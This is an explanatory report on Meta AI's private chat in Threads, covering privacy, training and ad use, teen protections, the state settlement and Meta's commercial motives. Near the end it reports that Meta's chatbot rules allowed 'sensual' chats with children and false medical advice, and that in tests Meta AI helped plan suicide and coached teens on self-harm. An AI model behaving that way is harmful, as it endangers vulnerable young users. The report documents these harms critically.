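When a post goes viral, wrong answers in private chats could together mislead more people than would read a public reply. A single public mistake is still worse than a single private one, because more people read it. But ten thousand people might send the flood photograph to Meta AI on the same morning, and if the search results are misleading, many of them will get much the same wrong answer. None of them would see that the others had also been misled.

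Other people can correct a public answer. If @meta.ai wrongly calls the flood photograph genuine, a passenger who was at the station can reply that the platform was dry, and the next reader sees both. This does not always work, since the correction may come late or be wrong, and many people will have read the answer and moved on. In the private chat, the passenger cannot reply. The user can ask a follow-up question, but the same model answers it, with its earlier mistake still in the conversation.

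Outsiders can also study public answers, which is how Renault and colleagues measured how often Grok agreed with fact-checkers. Nobody outside Meta can study private chats in Threads this way, so a fault that affects one language or one kind of news story could last for months before anyone noticed a pattern.

When a claim is spreading quickly, wrong answers are probably more harmful in private than in public, even though each private answer reaches only one person. When a question matters only to the user, such as whether a recipe in a post is safe for his allergy, asking publicly offers little extra protection, because few strangers would check the answer and he would have to disclose his allergy. Meta could reduce the problem without exposing anyone's conversation by publishing its assistant's answers about the most widely shared posts, with the sources it used, so that other people could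 point out mistakes.

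## What Meta does with the messages

Other Threads users cannot see a private chat with Meta AI, but Meta can. Meta stores the messages, and people working for it may read some of them. It can also use them to train its AI and, in most countries, to choose which posts and ads to show.

Suppose Maya sees a Threads post about a muddy walk. She sends it to Meta AI and asks, "Which boots would I need for this? I broke my ankle last year." The assistant recommends boots with a high collar and a deep tread, and she closes the app.

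### Which rules apply to Threads

Meta does not appear to have published privacy terms specifically for the Threads chat. In its July statement to Engadget, Meta described what people could do with the assistant but didn't say what would happen to their messages, so Maya has to work out the rules from broader documents.

Meta's *Threads Supplemental Privacy Policy* (2023) applies the company's main privacy policy to Threads and adds some details about the app. It predates the Threads inbox and does not mention Meta AI. ConductAtlas' *Threads Privacy Policy*, an automatically generated page that tracks changes to the document, dates the newest version to 3 June 2025, about a month before the inbox launched. It also records a new sentence saying that users' interactions with AIs "will be used to improve AI at Meta". But the sentence appeared alongside a link to Meta AI support, so it may belong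 to a help tool on the same web page rather than to the policy.

Meta's main policy, the *Privacy Policy* (2026), is better evidence. It allows the company to use what people exchange with "AI at Meta", its term for its generative AI features across all its products. Meta updated the policy on 23 July, four days before the Threads release. Neither policy makes an exception for Threads, so Meta's rules on AI chats almost certainly cover Maya's question.

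### Storing the message and finding an answer

Meta collects the prompt and any media in it, the assistant's response, any action the user requests and any feedback on the answer, according to the December 2025 text of its main policy, which ConductAtlas archived. Meta also collects metadata, or information about a message, such as when the person sent it.

Meta sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps an AI chat. It decides case by case, keeping information for as long as it needs it to run its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests. It has more specific rules for Facebook searches, which stay in a person's history until the person clears them. Meta deletes extra details about those searches, such as the device used, within six months.

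If the assistant cannot answer by itself, Meta also sends the user's messages and general information, such as their region, to "select partners", including search engines, according to its help page for the Meta AI app. A search company could therefore receive Maya's question about boots, and perhaps her remark about the ankle.

It is less clear whether a partner could learn who asked. Naidu (2025) compared the December policy with the previous one in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms. Meta had removed an assurance that it would not give third parties identifying details, such as a username, unless the user had included them in a message to the AI. Users can no longer rely on that assurance, though its removal does not prove that Meta now shares usernames.

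Courts and police can also ask for stored chats. Meta says it responds to search warrants, court orders and subpoenas, including requests from people involved in civil lawsuits. A court might be interested, for example, in a user's question about hiding money from a spouse.

### People who may read a chat

Software handles most messages, but Meta also uses what it calls manual review. According to the text archived by ConductAtlas, reviewers look for content that breaks Meta's rules, offer support when its systems detect that someone may need help, and label material to train software to make similar judgements. Reviewers may work for Meta or an outside contractor, and Meta requires them to meet privacy and security standards.

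Shibu (2025) reported in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* that Meta hired contractors to read real conversations with its chatbot in order to improve it. Several said they could see details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and two said they had seen selfies users had sent.

Meta responded that it deliberately limited the personal information contractors saw and told them how to handle any they came across. Both accounts can be true, since Meta could have limited this information without removing all of it. The workers' accounts show that contractors saw personal information, but not how often. None of the chats came from Threads, which did not get the assistant until almost a year later. Meta has not said what share of Threads chats people review, or whether reviewers can see usernames.

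Meta says that trained staff review stored voice recordings from its Quest virtual reality headsets on monitored systems, and that it changes the pitch to make the speaker harder to recognise. Written chats are harder to disguise. Software can remove a phone number fairly reliably, but a message that mentions a divorce, a small town and an unusual job may identify its writer even without a name.

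### Use in training

Meta may also use Maya's chat to train later versions of the assistant. If many people ask about boots and then complain that the answer ignored the weather, Meta can use those conversations to train a model that takes the weather into account. Meta says that information from people's interactions allows for "continuous improvement" of its AI features. This is a fair reason for wanting the information, because invented test questions are a poor substitute for what people really ask.

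Private details can end up in the training data. Meta acknowledges that its datasets may include names and other details that people provide when they use its AI. It says it may remove identifying details from certain data, but this is not a promise to remove them from every chat.

Maya's remark about her ankle is unlikely to appear in a model's replies to strangers, because one remark has very little effect on the model. But language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially passages that occur many times. The more immediate risk is probably that a reviewer reads the chat or that someone gains access to the stored copy.

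### From a question about boots to an advertisement

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to personalise posts and ads. It began notifying people on 7 October, and the change took effect on 16 December.

In Meta's own example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may then see recommendations for hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for hiking boots. Maya's question could therefore lead to her seeing boot ads on Threads. It could also affect what she sees on Instagram, because a Threads profile is part of an Instagram account, and on Facebook if she has linked her accounts in Accounts Center, Meta's tool for managing several accounts together.

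Meta said it was introducing the policy change "in most regions" and hoped to extend it everywhere soon. News reports at the time identified the exceptions as the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta's help page for the Meta AI app still says the use of chats for content and ads depends on the region, so at least some exceptions seem to remain.

Meta also excludes some topics from ad targeting: religious and political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. Maya's ankle is a health matter, so Meta should not use it to show her ads for ankle braces. It can still use her interest in boots, even though she mentioned both in the same message. Meta has not explained how its systems separate excluded topics from permitted ones or how often they fail.

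The exclusion covers only ads. In the July 2026 policy, Meta says it uses such protected information to personalise features and content, "but not to show you ads", so a conversation about an illness could still influence which posts a person sees. The list also omits many subjects that people consider private, such as debt, divorce or losing a job.

People in the affected countries can opt out only by no longer using the assistant. Meta points to Ads Preferences and its feed controls, which let people adjust the ads and posts they see. Maya could use them to see fewer ads for outdoor equipment, but they would not stop Meta from using her next chat.

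The policy drew criticism, partly because users could not opt out. Thirty-six groups urged the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate it, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*. Naidu noted researchers' concerns that companies could use such data to exploit people's vulnerabilities. Meta replied that chats are simply another signal, like following a page or posting a video about hiking, and that many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant.

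That comparison works for hiking boots but is less convincing for a long conversation, because people explain their reasons to an assistant and rarely do so when they like a page. Someone who asks how to tell their partner about three missed payments reveals much more than someone who follows a page about mortgages, who might be an estate agent. Debt is not one of the excluded topics.

### How other data shapes the answers

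Meta also uses a person's age, gender, location and interests to personalise the assistant's replies. In July 2026 it began using data from outside businesses, including information about purchases and games, to shape Meta AI's responses and the Facebook feed, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026). The change started in the United States and several other countries. If an outdoor shop had told Meta that Maya bought a winter tent, the assistant might recommend warmer boots without her mentioning the trip.

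The July policy also gave Meta more freedom to use information about ordinary messages. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that Meta added metadata about messages to the information it may use for personalisation, "subject to applicable law". The previous version listed only metadata about content. The new wording covers facts such as when a person sends messages, but not the messages' contents.

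### A friend's photo in the chat

Suppose Maya's brother Leo sends her a direct message on Threads with a photo of his children on the same ridge. She forwards it to Meta AI and asks, "Does this path look safe for a six-year-old?"

Until then, Meta's policy did not allow it to train its AI on the photograph. Late in 2025, a rumour spread online that Meta was about to train its AI on everyone's direct messages. Meta denied this in a statement quoted in Briefly's *Meta's Not Going to Scan Your Private DMs for AI Training*, saying that it trains on private messages with friends and family only if someone in the conversation has shared them with its AI. Meta had made this basic promise in 2023, in its *Privacy Matters*.

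Maya has now shared one, so the exception applies. Under the December text, a prompt includes media that "you or others" share with Meta's AI. Meta also says it collects information about a person when someone else gives the AI messages or content that the person has shared. So the photograph of Leo's children could become training material because of Maya's decision, which Leo may never hear about.

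The policy's list of uses treats a chat with the assistant more like a public post than like a message to a friend:

| Use by Meta | Chat with Meta AI | Message to another person | Public post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training its AI | Yes | Only if someone in the conversation shares it with the AI | Yes |
| Choosing posts and ads | Yes, in most regions | Metadata only | Yes |
| Checking for harmful content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

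Sharing a stranger's public post with the assistant makes less difference, since Meta may already train on public content. Sharing posts from private accounts, which only approved followers can see, is more of a problem. Meta has not said whether people can send those posts to the assistant on Threads, or whether the author would know.

Threads makes it easier for Maya to share Leo's photograph with a chatbot, because the assistant is in the same inbox as their conversation. In Meta's defence, she could have uploaded it to another company's chatbot anyway. Meta could reduce the problem by leaving forwarded messages and photographs out of its training data, and the assistant could still answer questions about them.

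### Deleting a chat or objecting to its use

Maya can try to delete the conversation from the Meta AI app, where a button under "Data & privacy" deletes all of a person's chats and the images or videos they created. Meta's instructions cover that app, its website and Vibes, an app for AI-generated videos. They do not mention Threads, so it is unclear whether the button erases chats from the Threads inbox.

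According to an older Instagram help page, if someone deletes an AI chat from their inbox and later starts a new one with the same AI, the earlier messages are no longer available. Threads may work the same way, but the help page describes only what the user can see, not what remains on Meta's servers.

Meta can take up to 90 days to delete content from its servers after a request, and up to another 90 to remove it from backups. If Maya asked on 1 January, a copy could remain until the end of June. Meta may keep information longer for a lawsuit, an official investigation or an inquiry into a breach of its rules.

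Deleting the chat would not undo any training that had already used it. The effect of one conversation is spread across a huge quantity of numbers in the model and mixed with the effects of all the other training data, and companies have no practical way to remove it.

The assistant may also have saved details about the user separately. In the Meta AI app and on its website, it can remember such details, and users can delete them in the settings or by typing a request such as "Forget that I'm a vegan". Meta warns that the assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently. Meta has not said whether this memory works in Threads, or whether something Maya says there could come up in another app.

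Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people in the EU can also object when a company uses their data on the basis of its "legitimate interests", the legal ground Meta relies on for AI training there. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it uses the data for direct marketing, it must always stop.

Meta provides an online objection form. In April 2025, it announced that it would train on EU adults' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI, and promised to honour the objections it received. An objection does not delete a chat or stop Meta from processing a message to answer it.

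The United Kingdom kept much the same right after leaving the EU, and Meta offers a form there too. But when Meta announced AI training in Britain in September 2024, it described using adults' public posts, so it is less clear that the British form covers private chats. A British user could still object under the law to Meta training AI on those chats.

Elsewhere, users' rights depend on local law. Meta's help pages for the assistant explain how to delete chats but don't mention a setting that keeps them out of training. A user in Mexico City may therefore only be able to delete chats after having them, while a user in Madrid can ask Meta not to train on future chats.

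### Private questions on a public feed

The best-known privacy failure involving Meta AI exposed people's conversations to other users. The Meta AI app launched in April 2025 with Discover, a public feed where people could post their exchanges with the assistant. In June, reporters found posts about medical problems, legal troubles and other personal matters, some from accounts that revealed the person's real name. Many of the users seemed not to know they had published anything.

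As Meta pointed out, chats were private unless a person tapped one button to share them and another to post them. But when many people publish their medical questions by mistake, the design is at least partly to blame, because few people expect a chatbot to have an audience. Meta later added a warning that posted prompts were visible to everyone.

Meta has not announced a similar feed for private chats in Threads. But in the five countries testing the public account, a person might tag @meta.ai in a reply when they meant to ask in the inbox. If Maya did this, her followers could read about her ankle until she deleted the reply.

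### What WhatsApp's private mode keeps from Meta

Meta already offers Incognito Chat on WhatsApp, which is designed to keep conversations with its assistant private from Meta itself. In May 2026, Meta was promoting the feature and described it as "Truly private — no one can read your conversation, not even us." According to *Meta’s confusing new approach to chat privacy* (2026), an article from the security software company Malwarebytes, the chats are temporary, WhatsApp does not save them, and they handled only text at launch.

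Incognito Chat relies on a system called Private Processing. The model has to read a message to answer it, so end-to-end encryption alone would not be enough. The user's phone encrypts the message so that only a sealed-off part of Meta's servers can decrypt it. Special hardware keeps that part's memory separate from the rest of the machine and from the staff who run it. Before sending anything, the phone checks a cryptographic proof that this part is running the approved software. To hide the user's internet address from Meta, an outside company relays the request. The system discards the messages after the session.

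If Maya asked about boots this way, Meta would have no readable copy to show a reviewer, use in training or use to infer that she is interested in hiking. She would still rely on Meta to have built the system correctly and on outside experts to find any weakness. Malwarebytes advises people to share only what they are comfortable entrusting to Meta, even in Incognito Chat. It also warns that because the messages disappear, someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot may have no record to use as evidence.

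The protection does not cover every conversation with Meta AI on WhatsApp. In its October 2025 announcement, Meta said that ordinary chats with the assistant there could help personalise a person's other accounts if they had added WhatsApp to Accounts Center. Meta must be able to read those chats to use them this way.

Meta did not announce an incognito mode for the Threads chat in July and has not explained why, though it already operates the technology. The main technical obstacle may be that people on Threads send the assistant photos and videos, which Incognito Chat could not handle when it launched.

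## Protection of young users

The Threads inbox is limited to adults, so teenagers probably can't use Meta AI there. Meta has not confirmed this, and it did not mention age in its July 2026 statement to Engadget.

### Whether teenagers can open the chat

The age limit on the inbox matters because the assistant's own limit is much lower. Meta AI's minimum age is 13, according to *Meta AI*, a guide from the eSafety Commissioner, an Australian regulator.

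When Meta launched Threads messages in 2025, it said only adults could use them "to start", which suggested that it might let teenagers in later. It kept the age limit when it added group chats that October, according to BusinessGhana's *Threads is getting group chats as messaging rolls out to the EU*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Meta does not appear to have lowered the limit since.

The parental controls for Threads give mixed evidence about whether teenagers can use direct messages. Meta's *New Parental Supervision Tools Coming To Threads* (2026) describes a sleep mode that mutes a teenager's notifications at night and turns on automatic replies. Automatic replies normally answer private messages, so they would make little sense for someone without an inbox. But the same announcement lists a control over who can tag a teenager and none over who can message them. Meta may have reused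 its description of Instagram's sleep mode, and the stated age limit is better evidence.

Teenagers in the five test countries may be able to question the public account, @meta.ai, but they would first have to switch their own Threads accounts to public, because Meta makes them private by default. Parents who use the supervision tools can decide whether to allow this change for children under 16.

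### How Meta decides who is a teenager

A 15-year-old who gave Instagram a birth date that makes her 19 can open the Threads inbox and talk to the assistant if Meta believes the date. The assistant will then treat her as an adult. The teenagers most likely to be using the private chat are therefore those who don't get Meta's protections for teenagers.

Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes how the company tries to find teenagers who gave an adult birth date. Meta estimates a person's age from their activity and considers reports from other users. If it suspects that someone is a teenager, it can put them in a Teen Account, which has stricter default settings. Someone who tries to change their age from under 18 to over 18 must show an identity document or let Yoti, an age-checking company, estimate their age from their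 face.

Meta looks separately for children under 13, who may not use Instagram or Facebook. Its software searches profiles for clues such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. In some countries, it also scans photos and videos for visual signs of age. In July 2026, Meta corrected its description of this scanning to say that the software does not use biometric data or identify the person in the picture.

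By May 2026, Meta was using its system for finding suspected teenagers on Instagram in the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and was extending it to the European Union and Brazil. Meta's announcement also covered Facebook but did not mention Threads. People log in to Threads through Instagram, so if Instagram moved a user to a Teen Account, Threads might lock that user out of the inbox. Meta has not said whether this would happen.

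People aged 16 or older who lose access to Threads by mistake under Australia's ban on younger users can prove their age to Yoti with a video selfie or an identity document, according to eSafety.

### Limits on the assistant and what parents can see

Meta restricts what the assistant will discuss with users it knows are teenagers. The default "13+" setting draws on film ratings and feedback from parents. Meta trained the assistant not to have sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). Parents can choose a stricter setting on Instagram, Limited Content, under which the assistant refuses more kinds of requests, but Meta has not published a list of which ones.

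A Meta help page says that the assistant "will not engage" with teenagers on the subject of suicide and will point them to help when appropriate. But in July 2026, Meta said it wanted the assistant to acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. The assistant could do both by responding with sympathy while declining to discuss methods, whereas a flat refusal could leave a distressed teenager feeling rejected.

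Parents who supervise an account on Instagram or Messenger can see up to ten topics their child has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days, and the teenager can see the same list. Parents cannot see the messages or the answers. The topics are broad. For example, "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health and substance use, so a question about a sprained wrist and one about drinking would look the same to a parent.

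The help page lists no switch to turn the assistant off, although parents can limit the time their child spends in the apps. In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities, individually or all at once (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters in all its apps, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026). It planned to build a version for teenagers limited to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

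### Alerts about self-harm

On 16 July 2026, eleven days before the private chat reached Threads, Meta began alerting some parents when their teenager's conversation with the assistant suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. It was already alerting parents whose children repeatedly searched Instagram for related terms, a measure Ortutay (2026) reported in February.

Suppose Tom, a 16-year-old whose mother supervises his Instagram account, tells Meta AI there that everyone would be better off without him. The assistant should direct him to a crisis helpline and encourage him to speak to an adult he trusts. Separately, a dedicated AI system checks the conversation for signs of risk, including subtle references to self-harm. If it flags the chat, a person reviews it before Meta sends his mother any alert. When a teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta sends the alert, accepting that some parents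 will get one without real cause.

Tom's mother would receive an alert that her son may be at risk, with expert advice on how to talk to him. Meta has not said whether the alert quotes his messages or whether Tom would know she had received it.

The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026, according to Good Morning America's *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Only parents who have set up supervision can receive them. Vikhyat's *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm* lists Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon, the company's virtual reality platform, as supporting the alerts. The article is a fairly weak source, but Meta's own announcement did not mention Threads either.

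Meta is also building a system to contact emergency services when a conversation with the assistant suggests that someone, adult or teenager, may be about to take their own life. This could matter more on Threads than the parental alerts, since adults can already use the private chat. Meta did not say which apps the system would cover. It already makes such referrals over posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 in 2025.

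### The controls that reach Threads

Threads now has its own parental supervision. Hutchinson wrote that it began in the Asia-Pacific region in September 2026, but Meta had announced an American launch in July. By October it was available in all regions and included the list of blocked accounts.

None of these tools shows parents anything about their child's conversations with Meta AI. Parents can limit the assistant only by limiting Threads as a whole. For example, a father who blocks the assistant after 10 pm has to block the rest of the app too.

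| Protection | Where Meta offers it | Meta AI on Threads |
|---|---|---|
| 13+ limits on answers | Teen Accounts | Probably covered, if Meta knows the user's age |
| Limited Content | Instagram | Not stated |
| List of topics for parents | Instagram and Messenger | Not listed |
| Self-harm alerts | Instagram, and reportedly Facebook and Meta Horizon | Not listed |
| Time limits and sleep mode | Threads and other Meta apps | Covered only as part of the whole app |
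| List of blocked accounts | Threads | Shows nothing about AI chats |

These gaps do little harm while teenagers have no inbox on Threads. They would matter much more if Meta lowered the age limit.

### Why Meta tightened its rules

Many of these protections followed a Reuters report in August 2025. Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots hold "sensual" chats with children and offer false medical information, according to the summary in Dawn's *Meta expands ‘teen accounts’ to Facebook and Messenger*. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and said it had removed the passages that allowed romantic conversations with children. The rules do not show how often such conversations took place.

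The same month, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, reported that in tests using accounts registered to teenagers, Meta AI had helped plan suicide and had coached users on self-harm and eating disorders. Meta has since made changes and adopted new models, so the tests are a poor guide to the assistant's current answers, but they help explain why Meta went beyond restricting romantic talk.

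Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (October 2025) set out new parental controls, starting with Instagram in four English-speaking countries. Meta presented them as a response to parents' worries about a new technology. Public pressure probably mattered at least as much, since families were also suing over chatbots they blamed for suicides. More than 70% of American teenagers had used AI companions by then, according to a Common Sense Media survey that Fortune cited, but the survey did not measure use of Meta AI in particular.

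In an inquiry opened in September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Meta's AI characters fit that description better than its assistant does, but a lonely teenager can treat a general assistant as a companion too.

For its July 2026 changes, Meta asked more than 75 mental health clinicians to review the assistant's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta did not publish how many responses the clinicians found appropriate.

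### The settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims by US states that Facebook and Instagram had encouraged excessive use among children and teenagers. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani reported in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that the settlement covers every state except Florida and New Mexico. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), forty-seven states joined the main agreement, worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

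The $18 billion usually cited is a maximum. Meta (2026) said it would pay about $12.7 billion over ten years. It will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments.

A federal judge signed the main agreement the same day and gave Meta six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta therefore has until late February 2027 for most of them, and a year for the age checks.

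Under the agreement, Meta can no longer rely on the birth date a person enters. It must check the age of every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states, using its own methods or commercial ones. After a year, according to the limits quoted by the digital rights group EFF (2026), a commercial method may mistake no more than 10% of users aged 16 or 17 and 3% of those aged 13 to 15 for adults. Meta must treat new users as teenagers if they have not had an age check within 14 days. Adults mistaken for teenagers can appeal, but the agreement does not limit how often the system may make this mistake.

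Teenagers will get a default limit of two hours a day across the two apps, which they can lift only with a parent's permission. Meta will also block most functions between midnight and 6 am and hide the number of likes. It must keep its existing content limits and private default settings for teenagers.

The agreement's terms do not appear to cover Threads. Meta says they apply to people under 18 on Instagram and Facebook, and EFF reads the agreement the same way. Neither lists any rule for the AI assistant. The timing of the case may explain this, since the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office traces its part in the effort to 2021, two years before Threads or Meta AI existed.

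The settlement could still affect Threads indirectly, because a Threads profile depends on an Instagram account. If an age check on Instagram identifies Lena as 15, Meta would have little excuse for still treating her as 19 on Threads.

The time limits on teenagers' use of Instagram may not cover Meta AI. Meta excluded direct messages from the limits so that teenagers could stay in touch with friends and family. Teenagers can talk to Meta AI in the same inbox, and Meta has not said whether those chats count as messages. If they do, a teenager who had used up the two hours could no longer scroll through posts but could still talk to the chatbot.

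### Whether the alerts help

The best argument for parental alerts is that a teenager may tell a chatbot something they have told nobody else. A helpline number is useful only if the teenager calls it, while a parent may be close enough to help in person. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, supported the alerts, saying that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if a child may be at risk. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) also cited the careful review that precedes an alert.

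The objection is that Tom might never have written the message if he had known his mother could hear about it. EFF makes a related argument about the settlement, under which teenagers who want looser limits must accept supervision that shows parents the usernames of the people messaging them. EFF calls this a "huge" privacy tradeoff. The AI alerts, which EFF was not discussing, harm teenagers' privacy in a similar way, and the harm is greatest for those whose distress is about a parent. A gay boy who fears his father's reaction has good reason not to confide in an assistant that might alert his father.

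A teenager put off by the alerts could turn to another company's chatbot, which might respond worse and alert no one. When it announced the settlement, Meta argued that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another.

Meta has published no figures on how many alerts it has sent, how many were false alarms or whether teenagers now ask the assistant less about self-harm. Still, when a teenager clearly describes a plan to hurt themselves, the chance of preventing a death outweighs the loss of privacy. The case for alerting parents is weaker when messages are ambiguous, where Meta has chosen to err towards telling them. A false alarm could discourage a teenager from confiding in the assistant again. Meta could reduce that risk by telling teenagers plainly, before they start a chat, what would trigger an alert, and by letting them name another trusted adult to receive it.

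## Why Meta put the assistant in the Threads inbox

Meta cited user requests as a reason for adding the private chat. It also had a commercial reason to keep people on Threads who would otherwise take their questions to another company's chatbot.

A man who reads a post praising a cheap rice cooker might wonder whether it is big enough for a family of five. Without an assistant in the app, he might copy the link and ask ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. He may not return to Threads that evening, and OpenAI or Google would know what he is shopping for. If he sends the post to Meta AI instead, he stays in the app, and in most countries Meta can use his question to choose the ads he sees.

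Meta earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). It also finished extending ads on Threads worldwide that quarter, so when the private chat arrived in July, extra time people spent on Threads was worth more to Meta than a year earlier.

The chat also has drawbacks for Meta. Every answer uses computing power, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on the July call that there was "nowhere near enough" of it to meet demand. Other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing power for well above what it had paid. A good answer can also shorten a visit. Someone who would have scrolled through two hundred replies to understand a joke will see fewer ads if the assistant explains it in a sentence.

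Meta has not published any measurement of whether the chat affects how long people spend on Threads. *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said in October that time per user had grown by more than 20% in a year. But Meta had also added group chats and web messaging in that year, so the growth is weak evidence about the assistant.

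### How many people use Threads and Meta AI

Meta publishes few figures about Threads or Meta AI, and none about the private chat. It gave the total for Meta AI in its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

| Measure | Latest figure from Meta | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of Threads | More than 500 million (July 2026) | Meta has given no newer count |
| Monthly users of Meta AI | More than 1 billion (October 2025) | Over a year old, and covers all of Meta's apps together |
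| Daily users of Meta AI | Up 60% since the Muse Spark rebuild (July 2026) | Meta gave no starting number |
| Users of the private chat in Threads | None | |

The private Threads chat can have contributed almost nothing to the 60% increase, because Zuckerberg announced the figure on 29 July, two days after Meta began gradually rolling out the chat. The public account may have added a little from May onwards, but only in five countries. Zuckerberg also said that people used Meta AI on WhatsApp more than anywhere else.

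Without a starting number, the percentage also doesn't show how many people use the assistant each day. A 60% increase after the rebuild could mean growth from 100 million daily users to 160 million, or from 300 million to 480 million. The daily number can't be worked out from the 2025 monthly total, because some people use the assistant every day and others open it once a month.

On 21 October Zuckerberg told investors that "Threads has now overtaken X in monthly actives", again without giving a number. Ehsan compared the claim with a stock market filing by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns X. The filing reported about 550 million users for X in March 2026 but did not define "users". If both companies counted users the same way and X had not grown since, Threads would have needed to grow by a little over 10% between June and October to pass it. That is plausible, but nobody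 outside the two companies can check it.

Other measures favour X. Ehsan cites outside estimates that Threads had slightly more daily phone users in October 2025, with 128.2 million to X's 124.7 million, but that X had 141.7 million daily users on the web and Threads only 7.6 million. X also led on phones in the United States, where advertisers pay more to reach people. These estimates are a year old, and Threads has since added messaging to its website, so the gap may have narrowed.

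Even a clear win over X would add little to Meta's revenue. SpaceX reported $538 million of advertising revenue, widely taken to be X's, for the third quarter of 2026, when Meta's total revenue was $64.6 billion. If Threads earned as much from ads as X, it would account for less than 1% of Meta's total. Meta probably hopes Threads will eventually earn far more, but for now the chat is more valuable as another place where people might get used to asking Meta AI.

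### Ads and paid plans

Meta does not appear to show ads inside conversations with Meta AI. In October 2025, it announced that it would use those conversations to personalise ads elsewhere, but told Fortune (2025) that it would not show ads in the conversations themselves. It said its focus at the time was building a good product for consumers. Meta could still introduce ads there once more people depend on the assistant.

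Product recommendations raise a similar concern. When Meta tested a shopping feature in its chatbot with American users, it did not disclose whether it earned a fee on purchases made through the chatbot's links. It also declined to comment on whether its advertisers got priority, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests AI Shopping Feature in Chatbot for US Users*. If the man looking for a rice cooker got a recommendation from such a feature, he would not know whether the manufacturer's advertising budget had influenced it. Meta has not announced the shopping feature for Threads.

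Meta began charging for extra use of its assistant in May 2026. The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* reported two monthly plans, at $7.99 and $19.99, starting in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. Both plans are part of a subscription called Meta One, and they raise the limits on creating images and videos with Meta AI and add extra features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta does not include Threads among the apps it names as examples on its page about the more expensive plan, and nothing suggests that people have to pay to use the private chat in Threads.

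Subscriptions are still a very small business for Meta. Its apps earned $1 billion from sources other than ads in the second quarter of 2026, less than 2% of the company's revenue. Much of that $1 billion came from businesses paying to send messages on WhatsApp, Li said on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026). Meta can afford to offer the Threads chat for free if it helps sell ads or leads people to something they will pay for later.

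### Side chats and the Muse agent

Meta has been adding its assistant to conversations in several ways. In May, it began testing side chats, in which the assistant privately answers one member of a group chat. These serve much the same purpose as the private chat in Threads, since both let someone catch up without telling others they are lost.

In Threads, the user chooses what to send the assistant, while in a side chat the assistant works from the group's messages. The side chat is more convenient for someone who has missed a long conversation, but the assistant also processes messages from people who did not ask it anything.

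In August 2026, Meta launched a more ambitious product, a personal agent called Muse. An assistant such as Meta AI mostly responds to one request at a time, such as a question about the date of a concert, while an agent can keep working towards a goal on the user's behalf, such as watching all week for returned tickets. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October, according to Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, which took about a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That is a fast start, but setting up an account takes much less commitment than using an agent every week.

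Zuckerberg told investors in July that messaging apps would become more important as people dealt with several agents, and that Meta was building "a platform for more agents" across its own messaging apps. Meta has not announced Muse for the Threads inbox, but someone who already asks Meta AI about posts on Threads would find it natural to give an agent a task in the same inbox. This probably explains the private chat better than any money Meta could make from it in 2026.

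Threads is unlikely to be central to that plan. Zuckerberg singled out WhatsApp, and in November Meta released a separate messaging app for Instagram. Meta's *Introducing Direct* (2026) describes the app as a place to chat with friends and family.

### Whether being built in is enough

On the July call, Li argued that Meta's "distribution advantages", meaning its ability to put a product in front of people who already use its apps, would let it offer useful AI to its 3.6 billion users. She said this should hold "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", although she expected the best models to open up further markets.

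Threads is good evidence for this view, since it caught up with a well-established network largely because Meta could send people there from Instagram. The same approach suits an assistant that answers small questions, because few people will switch apps for a slightly better explanation of a meme.

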